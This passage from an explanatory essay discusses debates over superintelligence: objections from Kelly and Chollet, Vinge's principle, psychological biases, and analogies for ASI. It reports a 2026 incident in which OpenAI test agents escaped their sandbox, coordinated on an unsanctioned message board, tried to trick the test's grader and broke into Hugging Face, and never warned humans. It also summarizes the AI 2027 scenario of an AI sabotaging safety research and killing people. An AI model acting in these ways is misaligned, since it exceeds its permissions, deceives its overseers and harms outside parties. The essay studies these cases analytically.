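Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found the magazine *Wired*, rejects both of Yudkowsky's lines. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argued that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly also thinks minds face the same trade-offs as other machines. A Swiss army knife does many things, none of them very well, and he expects the same of a mind designed to do everything.

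Chollet went further in a 2017 essay and denied that general intelligence exists. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky tested this on coin flips. Suppose a coin has come up heads M times and tails N times, and nobody knows whether it is fair. An old rule, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives

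probability of heads next = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%, chance of heads on the next flip. A cruder method that always predicts a 73% chance of heads is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. After a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule is almost as good on the 73% coin, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule moves towards a one-in-three chance of heads on every flip, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly.

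None of the three can beat chance on a fair coin, and the theorem is true because most possible sequences look like the results of one. But the real world is full of patterns, and there a person's way of predicting is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than always saying 73%. Yudkowsky made the same point about animals. When Chollet wrote that a human's intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus, Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon.

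This refutes Chollet's use of the theorem but not another of his claims. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that the bottleneck for human intelligence is currently the environment, not the brain. That may limit how much an ASI could do with its intelligence, but it doesn't make a more intelligent mind impossible.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a simpler answer to Kelly, using an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and there may be no single scale for measuring it. Yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author, because they beat him at each skill. In the same way, a machine that beats people at every ability is more intelligent than they are,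 however we weight those abilities.

Weights do matter when a machine is better at most things and worse at a few. These scores are invented:

| Ability | Person | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Planning | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Making sense of a cluttered room | 5 | 6 | 2 |

System A beats the person however the areas are weighted. System B beats the person unless the cluttered room counts for more than 57% of the total. It is also unclear whether System B meets the usual definition of ASI, which requires it to be superhuman in "virtually all" areas. It leads in three of the four areas, but someone who divided vision into ten abilities could say that it trails in ten of thirteen.

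Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that any way of listing all the tasks a mind might face and weighing them against each other would be arbitrary. They also think AI will probably remain jagged because it works so differently from a brain. They expect something like System B and consider System A much less likely.

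Their argument makes ASI, strictly defined, look less probable without making AI look less important. A system with System B's scores in mathematics, planning and persuasion could outmanoeuvre a government and still fail at a task as simple as locating a sofa. They add that a bizarre mistake on one easy task doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. If they are right, many people may be picturing the wrong thing when they imagine superhuman AI. Someone who expects it to do everything better than people do could be reassured by System B's mistakes.

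### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that writers who tried to work out where technology was heading felt "an opaque wall across the future". Five years later he discussed the idea by email with other futurists, including the programmer Hal Finney. In a message collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Finney wrote that if such a mind would be to us as we are to insects, we would have no more hope of understanding it than an insect has of understanding human society.

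If the wall were completely opaque, warnings about ASI would be as groundless as reassurances. Yudkowsky and others have therefore argued for a more limited claim, which they usually explain with the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, from a former reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed many articles, explains why nobody weaker than Deep Blue can foresee all its moves:

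1. Suppose you could say, in any position, exactly where Deep Blue would move.
2. You could then make those moves yourself.
3. You would therefore play as well as Deep Blue.
4. But you don't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves.

You can still predict some of Deep Blue's moves. If your queen takes its queen and one of its pawns can take yours, it will probably do so. You can also predict how the game will end. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, so they could foresee the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. As a program gets stronger, its opponents become less sure of its next move and more sure that they will lose.

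Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, as the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record. Over six games, this is the score to expect from a player about 60 points stronger, and an advantage that small doesn't allow anyone to predict the winner of a single game with confidence. An advantage of 800 points gives 0.99 points per game, and at that level anybody can predict the result, including people who don't know how the pieces move.

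The argument also requires a game where a player can do better than humans do. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives noughts and crosses as a counterexample. Any adult can learn to play it perfectly, so a superintelligent opponent could at best draw, using moves the adult could have chosen herself.

A person therefore doesn't need to picture what an ASI would do to have a reasonable opinion about who would win a conflict with it. Asking exactly how it would defeat us also has limited value, because any plan a speaker describes is one that a human thought of, and finding a hole in that plan doesn't make anyone safe. But speakers can abuse this argument, because "it would find a way" can be used against any objection and so isn't evidence for anything. The argument also doesn't answer Newport, who wanted to know how people would build an ASI, and human engineers ought to be able to explain their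 own plans.

### Where the chess example breaks down

The prediction that Deep Blue will win at chess depends on knowing that its goal is to win, and nobody has that knowledge about a machine that hasn't been built. If Bostrom is right that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, then an ASI would tend to achieve its goals, but people might not like the result. The chess example can't support Yudkowsky's claim that everyone would die, which needs separate arguments about which goals an ASI would have and what it would do to achieve them.

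Chess also has fixed rules, which limit what a stronger player can do. A beginner facing a strong program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows it won't reach out and knock the board over, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* puts it. Outside chess, no one has a complete list of what is possible. Yudkowsky's example in MIRI's reply is an air conditioner, which cools a house by compressing a gas and letting it expand. An educated person shown the design in 1517 would not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature depends on pressure. An ASI could surprise us in the same way if important laws of nature remain undiscovered, but less so if few remain.

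The other differences between chess and the real world make things harder for the machine. Both chess players see the whole board, but a planner in the real world can't see most of what it needs to know. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress requires only more intelligence. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading all the published research, because existing experiments contradict each other and nobody has yet done the ones that would settle the matter. This is a good reason to doubt that an ASI would cure cancer in an afternoon, but not a reason to think that people would keep up with it, because human scientists also have to wait for experiments, and an ASI might choose better ones and run more of them at once.

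Some things are unpredictable for any mind. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold every time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces it has grown about 240 million times, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper. Being cleverer hardly helps, because even someone who could measure the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely could follow it for only about four more bounces. However, good pinball players don't foresee 12 bounces either. They watch the ball and hit it again. Limits on prediction matter less to someone who can keep correcting the outcome, as people do when they manage companies and fight wars.

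Finally, both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and even the strongest program can't beat a beginner if it has only its king left. At the start of a conflict with an ASI, humans would control the power stations, the factories and the army. Whether the ASI's intelligence could make up for that depends on how much of that control people had already handed over, which can't be worked out from chess theory.

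### Psychological explanations

Campaigners and writers have offered several psychological explanations for why people fail to take ASI seriously. Most are based on well-known experiments on other subjects, and it is usually unclear whether anyone has tested the explanations on ASI.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read out lists of names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 people who judged whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Availability could explain why people who have seen many chatbot mistakes and no superhuman machines think ASI is unlikely. But people have also seen many films about robot uprisings, which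 should have the opposite effect.

A later experiment bears more directly on the third premise. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about easily imagined symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely if they were hard. So people sometimes discount what they can't picture. If the result carries over to ASI, asking an audience to imagine a mind far above their own could make them believe in it less.

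Another explanation is that people reject ASI because it sounds absurd. The best evidence for this kind of effect comes from experiments on logic. In *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed. People accepted valid arguments 89% of the time when the conclusion was believable, but 56% of the time when it was unbelievable. Nielsen, a physicist who worries about ASI, calls strangeness one of the barriers to engaging with the idea and compares sceptics to French aristocrats of the 1780s who could not conceive of a republic. He also admits that ignoring wild-sounding scenarios is usually a good idea. Polls don't suggest that absurdity is a large obstacle for the public, since most Americans already say that AI could threaten humanity. It may matter more for experts, who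 have a reputation to lose.

Scope neglect means people's concern hardly grows with the size of a problem. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Scope neglect affects how much people care about a danger, not whether they believe in it, so at most it could explain why believing in ASI has so little influence on what people do.

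Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found related evidence about extinction, though not about AI. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everybody was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. Since the first 80% includes four times as many people as the last 20%, the majority's answer is a mistake only if the generations who would never be born count for a great deal. When the researchers told another group that the survivors would go on to build a long and much better future, about three-quarters said the step from 80% to everybody was worse.

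People may also imagine ASI as a kind of person. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and all but one described the shapes as living beings. Similarly, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, found that about two-thirds of 300 US adults thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for conscious experience. Neither study shows that imagining ASI as a person makes it seem less likely. People might assume a human-like machine has human limits, or they might find it more frightening because it seems capable of hatred.

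Yudkowsky noticed a different problem when he tried to explain how much a superintelligence could learn from a webcam. He expected readers to object that it couldn't know how to interpret a flat picture. They would imagine a ghost in a box that knew only what someone had told it, and wouldn't use their own ingenuity to think of what it might work out. So he wrote a story about thousands of Einsteins who think for decades. Even with such a story, he warned on Read the Sequences, when you imagine what a superintelligence would say, you hear "only your own mind talking."

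The last explanation is that people think some abilities belong only to humans. The YouGov poll of spring 2026 included the claim that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. The claim came from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, but the poll did not name him. 83% agreed with it, more than with any other statement in the poll. But people who agree with the Pope don't necessarily think that AI has reached its limit. Since 65% accepted Pichai's claim about things we cannot imagine, at least 48% of the sample must have agreed with both.

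The Pope's statement is about understanding, but ASI is defined by performance. A machine could be the best matchmaker in the world without knowing what love means. A reader who commented on the Princeton post argued that machines will never match us in everything because they lack emotion. His example was a young man driving across America to meet a woman, who is thinking about her and doesn't see the lorry in front of him. The reader wrote that no self-driving car would ever make that mistake, and he meant this as a point in favour of humans. Belief in human uniqueness would be an obstacle to taking ASI seriously only if people concluded that machines can't do work that seems to require feeling, such as persuading voters or leading an organization. The YouGov poll didn't measure whether people draw that conclusion.

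### When disbelief needs no excuse

All these explanations assume that people who doubt ASI are wrong. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis criticized the habit of explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is, and named it "Bulverism." Even if people doubt ASI because it sounds absurd, it may still be impossible. Yudkowsky accepts the general principle in MIRI's reply to Chollet, where he writes that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument and promises to judge Chollet's reasoning on its own terms.

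Biases are also easy to find among believers. Kelly compares their view to a religion and remarks that people who think intelligence can solve every problem tend to like thinking. Yudkowsky first read about a Jupiter-sized computer when he was twelve. He conceded that arguing from such stories is a logical fallacy, but he suspects that science fiction helps people imagine worlds other than their own. Availability bias should affect believers too, since someone who has spent twenty years picturing ASI will find it very easy to picture. Nielsen criticises both sides. He says that much of the writing about the danger is overconfident and may confuse a plausible story with fact, and that many sceptics he has met never seriously tried to understand the best arguments they dismiss.

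An experiment could test whether beliefs about ASI depend on how easily people can picture the evidence. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same evidence in forms that are easy or hard to picture, then ask everyone how likely ASI is, when they expect it and how much it matters to them. If the groups' answers differed, the ease of picturing would be the cause, but the researchers still wouldn't know which group was closer to the truth.

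Nielsen thinks informed people disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions, and he compares the dispute to the early study of climate change. At the start of the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Physicists began to build satisfactory models in the 1950s and 1960s, and agreement followed in the 1980s and 1990s. A psychologist interviewing both men in 1905 might have found biases in each, but could not have said which was right about the climate.

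## Comparisons and demonstrations that make it concrete

People who warn about ASI usually compare it with something their audience already knows. A comparison can convey how well or how fast an ASI would think, how many copies could exist, or what goals it would have. Nothing familiar has all of these features, so every comparison leaves something out, and each also brings in details that don't apply to ASI.

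### Apes, conquerors and aliens

The comparison with other apes illustrates a difference in the quality of intelligence. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but its survival depends on what people decide to do with the forest, and it can't understand what a logging company is. Adding more gorillas, or faster-thinking ones, wouldn't change this. In Nielsen's summary, people argue from this comparison that if chimpanzees ought to be wary of humans, humans ought to be wary of creating something more capable than themselves.

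The gorilla comparison is imperfect because companies design AI systems, test them and decide how many there should be, whereas gorillas did none of this with people. The comparison also suggests a struggle over food and land, but people inherited those needs from evolution, and an AI might not share them.

Nielsen's objection applies to any comparison about machines escaping human control. Many people are used to technology that humans ultimately control. If they find a machine takeover implausible, they may dismiss the whole danger, including the danger that people would use an ASI against other people. The ape comparison doesn't cover that kind of misuse.

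Colonial conquest is a better comparison for thinking about a superintelligence's aims. Nielsen points out that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because they were in the way. He was writing about what humans do with power, but the example also answers people who ask why a machine would hate us, since it could harm us without hating us.

Conquest is a bad illustration of superior intelligence, though. The conquerors had better weapons and carried unfamiliar diseases, but they weren't cleverer than the people they conquered, and it's insulting to imply that they were. The example also understates the problem, because many conquered peoples soon learned to use guns and horses, whereas chimpanzees could never learn to run a logging company.

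Comparing an ASI to an alien species conveys that its aims could be strange, because people don't expect to know what aliens want. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Later in the essay, Amodei gives a reason to doubt that AI is very alien, which is that models pick up humanlike motivations from the vast amount of human writing they learn from. People can also decide not to build an ASI, whereas they can't decide whether aliens arrive. And aliens sound like science fiction, which Amodei has elsewhere blamed for making people take claims about AI less seriously.

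### A corporation and a country of geniuses

A corporation shows how much many people can do together. Thousands of employees can build an airliner that none of them could design alone. This resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, describes it as especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Corporations are also hard to switch off. Nielsen asks whether anyone could turn off Facebook or X if they proved bad for society, given how many people use them and how many powerful interests depend on them.

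Comparing an ASI to a corporation may reassure people too much. Employees can refuse orders, talk to reporters or resign, and a corporation can't make decisions faster than its people can discuss them. Courts and tax offices already deal with corporations, so a listener may conclude that they could deal with an ASI. Nielsen agrees that laws and institutions are a better answer than an off switch, but only if they keep pace with the systems they govern.

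The best-known recent comparison is Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei described an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

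In his 2026 essay, Amodei turned the phrase into an exercise by asking readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major country when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and they can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Amodei would worry about what the new country wants and about terrorists or dictators who might use it. Even if it were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote the essay to jar people and provoke a public debate.

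Unlike the ape comparison, the exercise gives the audience a task. It also doesn't specify the country's aims. Amodei admits that this makes the analogy imperfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives.

The comparison to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre has other faults. Fifty million copies of one model may share a blind spot and all make the same mistake, whereas 50 million people would quarrel and form parties. The word "country" suggests a foreign rival, although the data centre might belong to a company in California. The word "genius" suggests human-level ability. Someone who is a Nobel-level biologist, physicist and novelist at once would surpass any actual person, but the audience can still imagine her as a very good professor, which is not what Bostrom meant by a quality superintelligence.

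Some people doubt that so many geniuses would achieve much, because social obstacles or a lack of real-world data could make the extra intelligence nearly useless. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias with raising this concern, though he doesn't think either fully believes it. He partly agrees, noting that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and that particle physicists already have more theories than they have data to test.

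But he thinks a shortage of intelligence is slowing biology down. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer biologists might have seen this sooner. The example is persuasive about CRISPR, but it relies on hindsight, and nobody can list the discoveries that did have to wait for data.

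### Fifty times faster

Speed is the easiest feature to calculate. Amodei bases his range on the AI of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Take a mind in the middle of that range, 50 times as fast as a person:

365 days ÷ 50 = 7.3 days

A mind that thinks 50 times as fast as a human would live through a year of thought in just over a week. A ten-minute phone call would seem to it to last more than eight hours. If a government spent three months consulting the public about a new rule, the wait would feel like about 12 years. This comparison helps show why institutions might fail to keep up.

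It doesn't make the mind any better at thinking. Suppose a mathematician has a 2% chance of solving a certain problem in any year she works on it. Her chance of solving it within n years is

1 − 0.98^n

which comes to about 64% for 50 years. A copy of her running 50 times faster would have the same 64% chance within one calendar year, and a few thousand such copies working on different problems would transform mathematics. But if the proof needs an idea that she could never have, her chance is zero every year, and it is still zero after 50 years. In his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living like a dog.

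Speed also helps less when the mind has to wait for physical processes. A biology project might take a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. At 50 times the speed, the thinking would take less than four days, but the project would still take just over six months. Making the mind a million times faster would save only a few more days. Amodei expects that AI would gradually find ways around such delays, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Speed would shorten the search for such methods, but inventing them also takes insight.

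### The smell of gas

A listener can understand the arguments about superintelligence without feeling anything. In the forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a newcomer complained that logical arguments about it carry no sense of danger. The writer called an argument that stirs no emotion a "threatening but odorless gas", like natural gas before suppliers add a scent so that people notice leaks, and wanted a description as frightening as standing in a lion's enclosure. The post quotes the author Sam Harris, who said in 2017 that he was "freaked out by my inability to marshal the appropriate emotional response".

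Existing comparisons for superintelligence seem too narrow. Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player, conveys powerlessness, but people can laugh when asked to imagine the same thing in every human activity, or see Stockfish as just a tool, like a calculator. A dictator with an army of drones is frightening, but that example is about a person misusing AI, and it may persuade people that their own side should get it first.

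One reply suggested imagining how human civilization looks to a gorilla, or how an adult looks to a toddler who can't work out how the adult keeps discovering the toddler's secrets. It also said that a superintelligence would be to Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, as Mossad is to you, and that there could be a million of them. The original writer thought this reply had "nailed it". The toddler example is especially useful because everyone has been a toddler, and it shows a gap in understanding without violence. Its weakness is that most adults love their toddlers. The Mossad comparison has the opposite problem because it suggests an organization that has already decided to kill you.

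Another reader pointed out that films such as *The Terminator* had already given the public a picture of rogue AI. This reader thought the danger still felt less real than a terrorist group with a biological weapon, because history has many examples of enemies using new technology but none of a species cleverer than humans. People also thought rogue AI was a long way off. If this is right, a more frightening comparison won't help much.

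The gas comparison suggests two limits on how useful fear can be. The scent is useful because people smell it only when there is gas. A description of ASI that would frighten people equally whether ASI were two years away or impossible gives them no information about the danger. The scent also prompts people to leave the house and call the gas company. Someone who has just become afraid of ASI has no such obvious next step, and may end up feeling as powerless as the Minnesota truck driver.

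People may also forget a frightening story. When someone recommended Yudkowsky's story about Einsteins who think for decades, the person who had complained replied that they had already watched an animated version and forgotten about it.

### Planned demonstrations

A speaker can show people an agent at work instead of comparing AI with gorillas. The task should be one the audience can judge, which rules out some impressive ones. Someone who can't program, watching the agent that sped up Tobias Lütke's software, would have seen only scrolling text. But a county treasurer could give an agent last year's accounts, in which she already knows where the mistakes are, and see whether it finds them. She should choose the task herself, because a speaker could pick one on which the agent always succeeds.

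A before-and-after display gives the same task to an old model and a new one, which could correct the impressions of people who last tried a chatbot years ago. Amodei makes a similar comparison in his 2026 essay. He writes that three years earlier, AI struggled with elementary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, and that some of the strongest engineers he knows now leave almost all their coding to it. This understates what the earlier models could do, since ChatGPT was already writing short programs at the beginning of 2023. A fairer display would use tasks that weren't chosen for the contrast and include the new model's failures. Adding a model from halfway between would also show whether progress had been steady.

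Demonstrations for lawmakers have to show a problem that a law could address. Showing an agent helping a fraudster write convincing letters supports the case for rules against misuse, while showing an agent ignoring a restriction supports the case for rules about testing and containment. Legislators can act on either demonstration without believing in ASI, which may make these demonstrations more useful to them, though weaker as evidence about ASI. The presenter's interests also matter, because a company may benefit if demonstrating its product's dangers also shows how powerful the product is.

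Organizers can easily mistake an audience's excitement about a demonstration for a change of mind. To measure the effect, they would have to compare viewers with similar people who had not seen it, and ask both groups again some weeks later. The most widely seen demonstration of 2026 was unplanned, so it had no comparison group.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other. Some of them gained both, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

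OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It later gave three outside investigators access to its records. Two worked for METR and the third was a contractor for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The trouble began when OpenAI accidentally gave agents tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. One agent left a message asking for help, and others found it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents sent some 70,000 messages and files on their unsanctioned message board. Several of their joint projects aimed to trick the program that scored the test.

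This incident could teach the public that agents can act outside the task people have given them and can organize themselves. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek report on the investigation, says that many agents acknowledged in their messages that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, and that nearly all of these took part anyway. An agent named PHASEONE became a coordinator and gave others instructions, although nobody had assigned it that role. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that the agents together pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

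The news also introduced many people to agents, which hardly anyone had mentioned when Pew asked about AI in February. By early September, PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) was explaining to a general audience what an agent is.

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Fortune* that this was the first cyber attack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out, and that AI developers had long expected something like it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, thought the important facts were that no human was involved, nobody had intended it and it did real damage. Dagens PS's *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, a Swedish report that quotes Hobbhahn, concluded that a theoretical worry had become a documented reality.

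The attack involved many fast decisions, but it did not demonstrate superintelligence. Karl Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes a Hugging Face statement describing it as "thousands of small, automated decisions, executed at machine speed". Nothing in the published accounts required ideas beyond human understanding, and the investigators could reconstruct much of what happened by reading the agents' messages. The agents also succeeded only in computer security, one of the fields in which AI is strongest.

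Human carelessness also helped the models. They reached accounts on four other services too, and a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said that in several of these cases it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The article's headline compares the AI to a bear. An expert told Scientific American that OpenAI seemed not to have isolated or monitored the test particularly well. This makes the incident weaker evidence of extraordinary intelligence, but hardly more comforting, because it means AI can do damage in the real world long before it is superintelligent.

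### How people interpreted it

The early coverage drew on pictures people already had. Newport noted the AP's joke that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us". After the investigators' report came out, Congressman Ted Lieu went much further, writing that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack", and another commentator saw "a whole emergent AI society". These descriptions are easy to picture, but they suggest loyalty and sacrifice, which messages between agents don't establish.

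Simplifying a number can also make it more dramatic. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website for lay readers, counts down from 1,200 to zero in large type and provides more careful notes for anyone who looks further.

| Large type | Notes |
|---|---|
| 1,200 agents broke out and started coordinating | The site has data on 1,206 agents that were involved "somehow" |
| 700 hacked a company's private computers | Roughly 700 transcripts showed evidence of taking part |
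| 20 wondered if it was wrong | In at least 20 transcripts, the agent asks whether it should join this attack or other cheating or hacking |
| 3 considered warning humans | The site has three quotations on the subject |
| 0 did | METR looked for attempts to warn humans and found no evidence of any |

The countdown is memorable and mostly fair. But an agent that asks whether it should take part may be asking whether this is allowed or would work, and "wondered if it was wrong" makes the question sound like moral doubt.

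A reader of the technology newsletter Platformer dismissed the attack as "basically a marketing pitch" for OpenAI's models. Platformer called this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved.

The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, made a more serious case against the alarm, arguing that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right that the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report doesn't establish how much OpenAI is to blame. But he also wrote that the agents coordinated because people had instructed them to, which contradicts both OpenAI's account and METR's description of the message board as unsanctioned.

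The disagreement is partly about responsibility. OpenAI warned in its report that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That was true of the attack, but people at OpenAI had set the impossible tasks, and the company had disabled some of the models' guardrails for the test, according to a report that Bode quotes. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that hype about a rogue AI serves the company's interests and steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A legislator who pictures a rebellious machine may want to stop companies from building cleverer ones, while one who pictures a careless laboratory may want inspections and fines, and the evidence partly supports both pictures.

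Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the break-in had abruptly changed industry researchers' and executives' understanding of what safety requires, and that OpenAI had slowed its development of frontier models. Public opinion seems to have changed much less, since most voters already believed that AI could get out of control.

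## Scenarios, books and films

A scenario links many events in order, whereas a comparison with gorillas illustrates one feature of ASI and the break-in at Hugging Face was a single event. A scenario also includes dates and decisions by particular companies and governments, so readers can start in a world they recognize and see how it might turn into one with ASI.

Someone who argues that superintelligence is dangerous has to state premises, such as that AI will learn to do AI research, and readers can reject any of them. In a scenario, the same premise appears as an event, such as an AI taking over its company's programming work in March. Readers who are following the plot may accept it without noticing that it needs a defence. But if the event doesn't happen by its date, everyone can see that the writer was wrong, which is rarely so clear with an argument.

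### How AI 2027 tells its story

The best-known scenario about ASI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published online in April of that year. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good enough at programming to speed up the company's research. China steals one of these systems in early 2027. By the end of that year, OpenBrain's AI has improved itself from an excellent programmer into an ASI.

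Along the way, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research into its own safety. Someone leaks a memo about this to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and the AI designs a successor that serves its own goals. For two years life seems fine for most people while robots build factories that build more robots. Then, in 2030, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

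Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that got many things wrong but foresaw US limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. For *AI 2027*, his team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 people.

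The AI 2027 team found the hopeful ending harder to write. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, one of its members, said they had wanted an ending in which people slow down long enough to be confident that the AI is safe. They couldn't think of political events that would make this believable, so in the published version humanity gets lucky.

Critics often call *AI 2027* science fiction. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would really happen. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, but Kokotajlo said the events were still the team's best guess. A review in Inference Magazine recommended reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' "millenarian thought".

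The story gives Newport some of what he found missing in Yudkowsky's interview, because it describes steps between today's agents and ASI. But the dates of those steps depend heavily on the team's judgement. Critics have argued that the model behind the dates would predict early ASI almost regardless of its input data. Lifland accepted some objections, including several from the pseudonymous blogger titotal, and changed the model. He rejected the broader complaint that such exercises have little value.

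The title has also misled people. When the scenario came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but that AGI would probably come later. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI still probably won't arrive that year. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance, was 2028. By early 2026 he had moved it to about 2030, and Lifland's median for ASI was around 2036. The team added a note to the website in November 2025 to clear up the confusion.

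Lifland thinks the name "AI 2027" is part of why people paid attention to the date. A year in a title is easy to remember, but if 2027 ends without ASI, many people will remember that too, and may conclude that the danger was imaginary.

### Grading the forecast

Kokotajlo's team checked the 2025 part of their story in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they compared the speed of actual progress with the speed in the story. Overall, AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the individual results:

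| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, is 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
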